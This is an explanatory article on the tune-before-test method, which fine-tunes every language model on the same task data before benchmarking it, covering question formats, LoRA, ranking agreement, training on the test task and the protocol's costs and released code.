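# Tune-Before-Test: Fine-Tuning Every Model on the Same Data Before Scoring It

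## Background on benchmarks, rankings and fine-tuning

Tune-before-test is a way of comparing language models in which the evaluator trains every model a little further on the same task examples before testing it, so that models trained for that kind of test before their release keep no advantage. The research papers call it "train-before-test". *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first posted in 2024) proposed the method. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) then applied it to 61 models and 24 tests.

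Models are usually scored as their developers released them, with no further training. This is called direct evaluation, and it measures how well a model does a task today. The score after the shared training measures what Zhang and colleagues call "model potential", which is how well the model does the task once it and its competitors have all been fine-tuned on the same data.

### Benchmarks and scores

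A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Its makers usually split it into a training set, which model builders may use however they like, and a test set, which is reserved for scoring. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this split, together with open competition on the test set, as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Many benchmarks also have a small validation set, which builders use to choose between versions of a model without using the test questions. ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, has 1,119 questions for training, 299 for validation and 1,172 for testing.

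The score is usually accuracy, the share of test questions the model gets right. On a benchmark with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 27% is hardly evidence of any knowledge.

A few benchmarks appear often in this literature. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a short everyday scene and four possible continuations, only one of which makes sense.

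### Base models, instruction-tuned models and compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers call this main training run pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on how such text usually continues. Most developers therefore train the base model further on examples of instructions and good replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds, often in pairs, such as Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built their main analysis on 56 base models. They followed the practice of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, whose public leaderboard separated the two kinds for fair comparison.

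Models also differ in how much arithmetic went into them. The standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations: for each token, training spends roughly two per parameter on making a prediction and four more on working out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Its successor Llama 3 8B has barely a ninth of the parameters but saw 15 trillion tokens, and lands at 7.2 × 10²³. By this measure the two cost about the same to pretrain. Compute matters here because scores tend to rise with it, so anyone who wants to know whether newer models are really better than older ones has to compare models of similar compute.

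### Two ways of putting a question

A prompt is the text an evaluator gives a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms for describing what a prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt gives the task without any solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some before the real question, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. One illustration from the paper, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, asks for a translation into French, gives pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and ends on "cheese" with the French left blank. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they don't affect later prompts that leave them out. They can still change a score considerably. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one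 and 71.2% with several.

A second choice concerns what counts as the model's answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, illustrate it with a school question about the Earth's core. In slightly shortened wording:

| | Multiple-choice format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz. Answer: | Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: |
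| Continuations the evaluator compares | "A", "B", "C", "D" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
| Right answer | "B" | "iron" |

In both cases the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the continuations and takes the most likely one as the model's answer. The cloze format needs a correction because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. For example, if one answer is a single token with probability 0.05 and another has three tokens with probability 0.3 each, the second has a probability of only 0.027 and loses. Evaluators often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which gives −3.0 for the first answer and −1.2 for the second, so the second wins. Gu and colleagues list several such corrections, and published scores do not all use the same one.

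Both formats have drawbacks. In the cloze format, the model never sees the other options, so an option like "none of the above" does not work. In the multiple-choice format, the model has to answer with a letter, which is an odd way to continue a text, and small base models often cannot do it. Which format gives higher scores depends on the benchmark. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models on eight benchmarks in both formats, without worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with lettered options and 41.5% in cloze format. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a text, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in cloze format.

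The format can also change whether one model looks better than another. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format, the two were almost level at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta used the multiple-choice format and reported 67.6% and 78.6%, an 11-point lead for Llama 3. Both sources put 25 worked examples in the prompt.

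### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. For each question, the model assigns some probability to the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. A few-shot prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

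Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, so each task produces a complete new copy of it. This requires a lot of compute and storage when there are many models and benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues needed 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. They therefore used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that require less of both. The best known of these is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

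LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would replace it with W + ΔW, where ΔW is as big as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a single task is much simpler than its size suggests, and restricted it to the form

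ΔW = B × A,

where B has d rows and only r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number called the rank. In GPT-3, where d can be 12,288, a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, the matrices B and A together hold about 98,000. At the start of training B consists of zeros, so the addition is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. For GPT-3 as a whole, the method cut the number of trained parameters by up to 10,000 times and the memory for training to about a third.

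Tune-before-test needs a fine-tuning method that does not leave some models half-trained, since that would make their preparation unequal, so it matters whether LoRA teaches a model as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two methods across LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning if it covered all the model's layers. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's added matrices could store. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and measured how well they predicted the training text rather than their benchmark accuracy, so the results are good but indirect support for using LoRA in an evaluation.

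### Measuring whether two rankings agree

A benchmark turns a set of models into a ranking, and much of the case for tune-before-test rests on whether rankings from different benchmarks agree. The papers measure agreement with Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938. It looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

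τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Say one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Four models make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The rankings disagree about AB and agree about the other five, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0. In so short a list, moving a single model can change τ a lot. If the second benchmark had instead ranked the models D, A, B, C, the rankings would disagree about three of the six pairs and τ would be 0.

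When there are no ties, two rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs. Zhang and colleagues report an average τ between benchmarks of 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 under tune-before-test, which correspond to agreement on about 76% and 88% of pairs.

τ takes no account of distance. Two models that swap places over a tenth of a percentage point lower it exactly as much as two that swap over twenty points. Some of the disagreement in any such figure is therefore noise between models that are practically tied, and even two excellent benchmarks would be unlikely to reach 1.

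### From shared training sets to models as released

Training every model on the same data before comparing it was once routine, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe in the appendix to their paper. Classic benchmarks came with a reasonably large training set and a test set, and everyone trained on the training set and reported results on the test set. Language models of the 2010s were evaluated this way too. They had to learn each benchmark's task from labelled examples, and all of them learned from the same examples. Researchers made the fine-tuned copies only to see which underlying model was better.

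Rankings from that period could be quite stable, at least in image recognition. Zhang and colleagues recount that scores often shifted with seemingly minor changes to the test images, but models ranked in largely the same order on other image collections as on ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark.

In 2020, GPT-3 changed how researchers prepared models for tests. Brown and colleagues called fine-tuning the most common approach of recent years but chose not to use it, because they wanted to know what one model could do across many tasks without special training for any of them. They also wanted to avoid collecting a large labelled dataset for every new task, which is laborious, when people can manage with an instruction and an example or two. GPT-3 did not beat fine-tuned models on every task, and it struggled on some reading comprehension tests, but it sometimes matched them when given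 examples in the prompt. This method, few-shot prompting, became standard, arguably because it was so much simpler, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

One of the GPT-3 paper's criticisms of fine-tuning also applies to tune-before-test. A model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn quirks of that dataset, and its score may exaggerate how well it does the real task. This is a good reason not to treat a score after fine-tuning as a measure of skill outside the benchmark. The quirks distort comparisons between models less, since every model has the same chance to learn them, though some may benefit from them more than others.

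Once evaluators stopped training the models, all the serious preparation happened inside each developer's own training run, on data that the developer chose and often kept secret. Some of those runs included many examples of the kinds of task used in benchmarks. Putting the same five examples in every prompt does little to even this out when one model has already trained on hundreds of thousands of similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021, when they argued that evaluations should account for the resources used to adapt each model.

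Under the classic arrangement, models shared a training set that could be everything they learned from. Tune-before-test brings back the shared training set, but only for a last step of fine-tuning that leaves each developer's pretraining unchanged. For multiple-choice questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 30 million tokens of shared examples. Llama 2 had already seen about 67,000 times as many tokens in pretraining.

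## How models come to a test unequally prepared

Some developers train their models on many benchmark-style questions, and others use hardly any. The training questions don't have to include any from the benchmark itself.

### Training on the test task and contamination

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks while training a model. Contamination is narrower and means that actual test questions or answers are in the training data. For example, a model is contaminated if its web data includes a page of MMLU test questions with the answers, which it may then reproduce. If a developer instead adds 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams, the model sees no MMLU questions but learns to answer a list of lettered options with a single letter, so it will probably score higher on MMLU.

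Researchers agree that test questions should stay out of training data, but developers are free to train models on the test task, including on a benchmark's own training set. People want models that can answer questions, and many influential instruction datasets contain benchmark training data or derive partly from it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It becomes a problem when someone compares two models by their scores, because one may score higher only because it had more training on the task.

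### How the practice gets into training

The most direct way to prepare a model for a test is to mix instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen team did this because earlier research had found that such data improved zero-shot and few-shot performance (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). They also removed every instruction example that shared 13 consecutive words with the test set of any benchmark they reported. This filter targets contamination but keeps the remaining instruction data, so a model can pass a contamination check and still be well prepared for the test. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the later Qwen 1.5 models also had instruction data in their pretraining.

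When the research institute Ai2 announced a new version of its open language model in *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), it said it had been working to improve a few key metrics, such as MMLU. It added Flan, a large collection of instruction data, to the pretraining mix, and used all its Flan data in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The MMLU score rose by 24 points to 52, so the previous version had scored about 28, barely above guessing. Ai2 also filtered its web data more strictly, removed more duplicates and changed the architecture, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the rise came from Flan.

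Another approach is to rewrite ordinary data as tasks. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) describes turning raw datasets into fixed forms for question answering, summarisation and similar tasks to train Stable LM 2, a small model from Stability AI. Together with some instruction data, this material made up only about 1% of the model's training, but it still came to about 6.8 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the shared multiple-choice data of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The model went through those 6.8 billion tokens three times.

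Developers can also prepare a model for benchmarks without adding task data, by using benchmark results to choose how much of each kind of text goes into pretraining. They train several small models on different mixtures and use the mixture that scores best. Bellagente and colleagues compared six mixtures using models of about a billion parameters. They warned that tuning a mixture on test tasks is expensive and risks fitting the model to those particular tasks. According to *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team chose its mixture through similar trial runs, gave more weight to relevant, high-quality data towards the end of training, and filtered all evaluation sets out of the data. Meta reported extensive experiments on the data mixture for Llama 3.

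Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports that finishing the training on small amounts of good code and mathematics raised scores on key benchmarks. The researchers kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of this last phase to test how well the model could handle tasks from a few examples. As an experiment, though, they gave an 8-billion-parameter model the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder collection of mathematics problems. The model's scores on the validation questions rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively.

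Developers have continued to use benchmarks to guide training since then. Google's researchers used several standard benchmarks as probes during pretraining, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) presents a formula for finding the best data mixture for a large model from small trial runs. The formula targets performance on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K.

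### Choosing pretraining data to match a benchmark

Researchers at Apple made this kind of selection explicit, which let them measure its effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. The method converts the chosen benchmarks' training examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It ranks the documents by similarity to each benchmark example and scores each document by its best rank. A small classifier then learns to predict which documents score in the top 10%. The whole collection is far too large to compare directly, so the classifier sorts it instead, and the model trains only on the best-scoring tenth.

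The tests of BETR covered more than 500 models and ten benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The best existing selection methods needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute as BETR to reach the same performance, and training on unfiltered data needed 4.7 times as much. In a larger run, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the average benchmark score was 66.5% with BETR, 64.8% with the strongest earlier method and 63.3% without filtering.

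Leaked test questions do not explain these gains. Selecting documents by their similarity to the test sets worked no better than using the training sets (62.4% against 62.3%), and removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

The gains were also fairly specific to the chosen benchmarks. On 39 other benchmarks, the large BETR model averaged 44.2%, while the model built with the earlier method averaged 46.3%. The effect is clearest when the data targets a single benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model with data chosen for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU. A model with the same size and amount of training, but with data chosen for MMLU, scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

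BETR selects documents mainly for their subject matter, so some of its gain presumably comes from real knowledge. A model trained on more text about school science should learn more science. Preparation therefore includes useful learning as well as familiarity with a test's format, and a benchmark score does not separate the two.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

To find out how much preparation affects published comparisons, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They included only models whose number of training tokens was public, so that they could estimate training compute, and checked that no model's technical report mentioned fine-tuning. They couldn't measure each model's preparation directly because most of the training data is secret. Instead, they compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained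 after it, because technical reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices in late 2023.

To compare the two groups at equal compute, the researchers fitted an equation to the results on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c_e is the point, on the same logarithmic scale, at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the max(0, …) term is zero and extra compute makes no difference.
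- α is the slope above that point, or how much accuracy rises with each step in log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ (theta) is the average lead of newer models over older models with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and practically 0 on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.
- ε (epsilon) is random noise, the part of the score that the other terms leave unexplained.

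To illustrate the equation with made-up numbers, suppose accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at 10²² operations and gains 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 0.523. The equation gives newer models the same lead at every level of compute, which is a simplification.

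The estimate of θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, so at equal compute, newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, even though the researchers counted each model family as a single group because its models share data and methods. The equation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on each benchmark.

The leads depend little on the exact dividing date. They were 7.4 and 15.8 points with a dividing date of September 2023, and 5.6 and 14.6 points with January 2024. In a separate test of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the leads were 6.3 and 15.4 points.

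Models trained on both English and Chinese text also led models trained mainly on English, by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This split overlaps with the split by date, but several of the bilingual families, such as Baichuan and InternLM, have models from before November 2023, while Gemma and Llama 3 are newer and mainly English. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the language comparison as a check on their findings. The date is only a stand-in for how developers trained their models, and developers changed more than one thing in those years. Newer models might lead because they know more, have memorised test questions, or have practised the format.

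### The same questions in another format

An experiment with question formats helps to separate these explanations. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the cloze format for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and lettered options for MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all their models on ARC and HellaSwag in the cloze format, then tested them again with the questions rewritten in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options. For MMLU they did the reverse and removed the letters.

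They also fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from the training sets of multiple-choice benchmarks other than MMLU, then retested the models on the lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag. The table gives the absolute value of θ in each case.

| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
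| HellaSwag | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.009 |
| MMLU | 0.008 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

(The lettered MMLU figure is slightly lower than the 0.073 in the main analysis.)

In cloze format, newer and older models of equal compute scored about the same on all three benchmarks. With lettered options, the newer models were 11 to 12 points ahead on ARC and HellaSwag, although the questions, correct answers and models were the same. None of the differences in the cloze column or the last column was statistically significant.

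If the newer models had memorised ARC questions with their answers, they should also have had an advantage in cloze format, where the right answer has the same wording. Greater knowledge should have helped in both formats too, since a model that has learned that the Earth's core is mostly iron should find "iron" a likely continuation with or without a B in front of it. Practice with lettered options would help only when there are letters, which is where the newer models' lead appeared. Giving all the models similar practice removed most of that lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they have more knowledge.

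Other evidence suggests that knowing a fact and picking it from a list are partly separate skills. Small models often strongly favor "A" whatever the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use facts in different kinds of task during training. The model could typically complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question after 85,000, and answer a multiple-choice question after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps.

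Newer benchmarks provide another test of the contamination explanation. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard, partly because models seemed to have trained "on benchmark data or on data very similar to benchmark data". That description covers both contamination and training on the test task. The replacements included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with restricted access, and MuSR, a reasoning test that was then quite new. Hugging Face considered both free of contamination. Newer models still led at equal compute, by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR. These leads are small, but so is the spread of scores on both tests. As a share of the gap between the best and worst models, the leads were 14.5% and 12.1%, compared with 15.3% on MMLU.

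The format experiment does not fully rule out contamination. A model that had memorised MMLU questions and the letters of their correct answers would benefit more in the lettered format than in cloze, so the MMLU result alone fits both explanations. ARC and HellaSwag are better evidence because the leaderboard did not use letters for them, but lettered copies of those questions may have circulated too. θ is also an average over many models, so a few contaminated ones could go unnoticed.

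The cloze format may also hide real differences in knowledge. The models that Lee and colleagues tested scored far lower on ARC-Challenge in this format than with lettered options. If removing the answer options hurts strong models most, a real lead could shrink along with the scores. The fine-tuning result makes this less likely, because the newer models' lead almost vanished after fine-tuning even when the options kept their letters.

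GSM8K has no answer options to remove, so the experiment cannot explain its 19-point gap, the largest of all. Contamination could account for some of it, since Hugging Face listed GSM8K among the benchmarks whose data had ended up in instruction datasets. But this gap also fell to about half a point once all the models were fine-tuned on the same mathematics problems, and memorised answers should have kept the newer models ahead.

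## The protocol step by step

Tune-before-test adds a training stage to an ordinary benchmark test. An evaluator who wants to compare several models on one benchmark does the following.

1. Choose the models and the benchmark. The evaluator must be able to train every model, and the benchmark needs a training set or a substitute with the same kind of task.
2. Fix a training set, a validation set and a test set. All the models use the same three sets, and no question belongs to more than one of them.
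3. Fine-tune each model separately on the training set, starting from its released weights. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Repeat this with several learning rates.
4. Score all of a model's checkpoints on the validation set and keep the best one.
5. Score that checkpoint on the test set.
6. Rank the models by their test scores.

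For each new benchmark, the evaluator starts again from the released weights, so fine-tuning for one benchmark does not carry over to the next.

Steps 3 to 5 can also be written as a formula. Let m(η, e) be model m after e epochs at learning rate η (eta), and let A(x, S) be the accuracy of model x on question set S. Then

(η\*, e\*) = the pair (η, e) with the highest A(m(η, e), validation set)

score of m = A(m(η\*, e\*), test set).

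Direct evaluation would simply report A(m, test set).

Zhang and colleagues use three learning rates and five epochs, which gives each base model 15 checkpoints per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the evaluator scores all 15 on the 299 validation questions, then scores only the best one on the 1,172 test questions. If that checkpoint gets 81% on the validation set and 79% on the test set, the model's score is 79%, even if another checkpoint would have reached 80% on the test. Choosing the checkpoint by test score would reward models for lucky variation between checkpoints, and the models with the most checkpoints would gain the most.

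### Two recipes

The two main studies carried out these steps differently. The table labels their methods the 2024 and 2025 recipes, after the years the papers first appeared.

| | 2024 recipe (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | 2025 recipe (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 56 base models, up to 70 billion parameters | 61 base and instruction-tuned models, up to 14 billion parameters |
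| Training data | One collection per type of task: about 100,000 multiple-choice examples or 600,000 mathematics examples | Each benchmark's own training set, 1,000 to 50,000 examples |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA additions of rank 8 |
| Epochs | 3 | 5 |
| Learning rate | Set in advance, with exceptions for some models | Best of three on validation data |
| Checkpoint | End of training | Best on validation data |
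| Solved examples in the test prompt | 5 for MMLU and GSM8K | None |
| Fine-tuned models | 56 × 2 = 112 in the main analysis | 61 × 24 = 1,464 |

The biggest difference is in the training data. For multiple-choice questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used MMLU's auxiliary training set, which has the same format as MMLU but a different mix of subjects. For GSM8K, they combined MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, two public collections of mathematics problems with solutions. They could therefore test one fine-tuned copy of a model on several benchmarks, as in the experiment with question formats.

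Zhang and colleagues trained a new copy of each model for every benchmark, using that benchmark's own questions, so that the training matched the test more closely. This requires a usable training set, and they considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. To save compute, they used at most 50,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

The choice of training data can matter as much as the amount. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the same base model can score very differently on reasoning tasks depending on which training set was used.

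### How small the datasets are

Both recipes use little data compared with pretraining. Even the Pythia models, which had the smallest pretraining sets in the 2024 study, were pretrained on 300 billion tokens. The multiple-choice examples amount to 0.01% of that, and the mathematics examples, at about 200 million tokens, amount to about 0.07%.

By other standards, the datasets are large. The 2024 study trained on 64 examples at a time, so three epochs took about 4,700 weight updates on the multiple-choice data and about 28,000 on the mathematics data. Someone who writes a new benchmark of difficult questions can rarely supply another 600,000 for training. The 2025 recipe needs much less data. On ARC-Challenge, each model trains on just over a thousand questions, five times each.

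Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call for the "same, sufficient" amount of data, and "sufficient" is the harder condition to check. There must be enough data for even the least prepared model to reach saturation, the point after which more practice no longer raises its score. Otherwise a model that began with more practice may still be ahead when fine-tuning ends.

### The same data at different learning rates

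The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. If it is too low, the model may still be learning when training ends, while too high a rate can damage what the model already knew. The best rate differs between models, so using one rate for all of them would put some at a disadvantage. Tune-before-test therefore trains every model on the same data, but each at a rate that suits it.

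Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first set the learning rate by model size, using 2 × 10⁻⁵ for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for larger ones. The higher rate lowered benchmark accuracy for the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models, so the researchers used the lower rate for them too. Otherwise, these models would have ranked lower because of a poor training setting.

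All of these exceptions were models trained after November 2023. Older models of similar size kept the standard rate, so the exceptions helped the newer models. That bias would work against the study's main result, which is that newer models lose their lead after fine-tuning.

The opposite worry is that the standard settings happened to suit the older models. To test this, the researchers tried five learning rates, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, on the multiple-choice data. They then gave each newer model the rate that produced its highest MMLU score and left the older models at their original rates. This deliberately favored the newer models, but their estimated lead rose only from −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points and was still not statistically significant. Before fine-tuning, their lead was roughly 7 points.

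The five rates seem to have covered the useful range. No model did better below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and only Pythia 70M, the model with the least pretraining compute, did better above 2 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers ran this check only on the multiple-choice data, so it is weaker evidence that the range suits GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues searched over the same three learning rates for every model, 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. The highest is above the range that suited most models in the 2024 study, but the rates are not directly comparable because that study did not use LoRA.

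The search may have made little difference. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Zhang and colleagues used fixed training settings for all the models, and fine-tuning still raised the average Kendall's τ between benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.74. In the final version, which used the search, it rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The versions must also differ in other ways, because a search over fine-tuning rates cannot explain the change in the direct-evaluation figure from 0.51 to 0.52.

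### Other choices that can favour a model

An evaluator can also favour a model by giving it more attempts. If the evaluator chooses from 15 checkpoints of one model and 30 of another, the larger set is more likely to include a very good one. A separate test set removes the benefit of a lucky validation score, but not of a checkpoint that really is better. For a fair comparison, the search budget (the number of settings the evaluator tries for each model) should be the same unless there is a good reason to vary it.

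Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each instruction-tuned model both with and without its chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and kept the version that did better on the validation set. They tried both because these models are usually trained on conversations in this layout. A benchmark question without it may not resemble their training data, but on some tests the layout may hurt performance. The researchers made the same choice in direct evaluation, again on validation data, so the template does not account for the difference between the two methods. However, instruction-tuned models had twice as many candidates as base models.

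*No Second Run* (2026) takes this idea further by recommending that evaluators score a base model under several protocols and take the highest result, because a single protocol may underestimate what the model can do. It also uses unequal fine-tuning budgets when comparing checkpoints from different stages of one pretraining run. All the checkpoints were fine-tuned on the same small dataset, but the amount of fine-tuning depended on the stage, since early checkpoints were worse at following instructions. This may bring weak checkpoints closer to their best performance, but the evaluator has to decide how much extra training is fair, and that decision can change the ranking.

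Another choice concerns benchmarks without a validation set. Zhang and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training data for this purpose. A benchmark with 1,000 training examples would then have 800 for training and 200 for validation. Every model loses the same examples, so the split does not directly favour any of them, but a small validation set makes the choice of checkpoint less reliable. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

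√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that gets 70% right, this is about 3.2 percentage points with 200 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. Checkpoints of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing them is more precise than these figures suggest. Even so, an evaluator with 200 questions can easily pick a checkpoint that is a point or so worse than the best one. These random errors add some noise to the final ranking.

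When no checkpoint beat the original model, Zhang and colleagues reported the score from before fine-tuning. This was rare and happened mostly with models under 500 million parameters, which performed close to chance both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers add that some models may have already learned from the training sets during pretraining, since the sets are public. For such a model, the original score is a reasonable estimate of its potential, because it already reflects training on that data.

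The rule also protects a model from a fine-tuning run that went wrong, but it can hide a failure of the method. If a model was poorly prepared and none of the three learning rates worked for it, its original score is ranked beside the scores of models that did benefit from fine-tuning. Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting how often the rule applied and to which models. They should also use validation scores to decide whether the rule applies, since taking the better of two test scores would give the model an extra chance on the test.

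LoRA could also leave some models less prepared than others. Zhang and colleagues used a rank of 8 and a scaling factor of 32, and they list incomplete adaptation among the possible reasons their rankings still disagree in places. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this risk by training all the weights. To save computing resources, they instead limited training examples to 600 tokens, after checking that fewer than 5% were longer.

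### What the extra training costs

Fine-tuning takes much more compute than scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to fine-tune all their models and about 400 to score them on the benchmarks.

Part of the difficulty is the hardware that large models need. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters could be trained on one processor, those with 10 to 30 billion needed a server of H100s, and the largest needed two servers. The researchers kept their search for good settings small to limit the computing required.

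The same work would add little to the compute a developer already uses. For Llama 2 7B, training for three epochs on both datasets from the 2024 recipe takes about 1/2,900 of the compute used for pretraining. But evaluators usually have smaller budgets than developers, and they have to fine-tune every model they compare.

The 2025 recipe reduces the compute needed for each run by using smaller datasets, LoRA and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues could do much of the work on older processors, including some with 32 gigabytes of memory. But they needed far more runs. Their 1,464 fine-tuned models are only the best ones from the search. A full search over 24 benchmarks would take 6,120 training runs, given 37 base models, 24 instruction-tuned models, three learning rates and two layouts for the instruction-tuned models.

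Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could recover some of the cost of fine-tuning by using fewer benchmarks, because rankings after fine-tuning carry over from one benchmark to another. In the 2024 study, fine-tuning and scoring together cost 26 times as much as scoring alone, so one benchmark with fine-tuning would have to replace 26 without it to break even. The ratio should be lower for the 2025 recipe, which uses smaller training sets, so the argument is more plausible there.

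### The released code

Zhang and colleagues released their code as LM-Harmony, through the socialfoundations account on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the documentation of socialfoundations' *LM-Harmony*, a user runs one command for each combination of model and benchmark. The example in the documentation fine-tunes Pythia 70M on ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. Its main options correspond closely to the steps of the protocol:

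| Option | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `--base_model` | The model to fine-tune |
| `--task_name` | The benchmark |
| `--dataset_param.max_num_train 50000` | The limit on training examples, with similar options for validation (1,000) and test (10,000) |
| `--train_param.num_train_epochs 5` | The number of epochs |
| `--eval_before_train` | Scoring the model as released |
| `--eval_every_epoch` | Scoring after each epoch |
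| `--train_param.metric_for_best_model` | The measure that decides which checkpoint is best |
| `--dataset_param.apply_chat_template` | Use of the model's chat template (not part of the example) |

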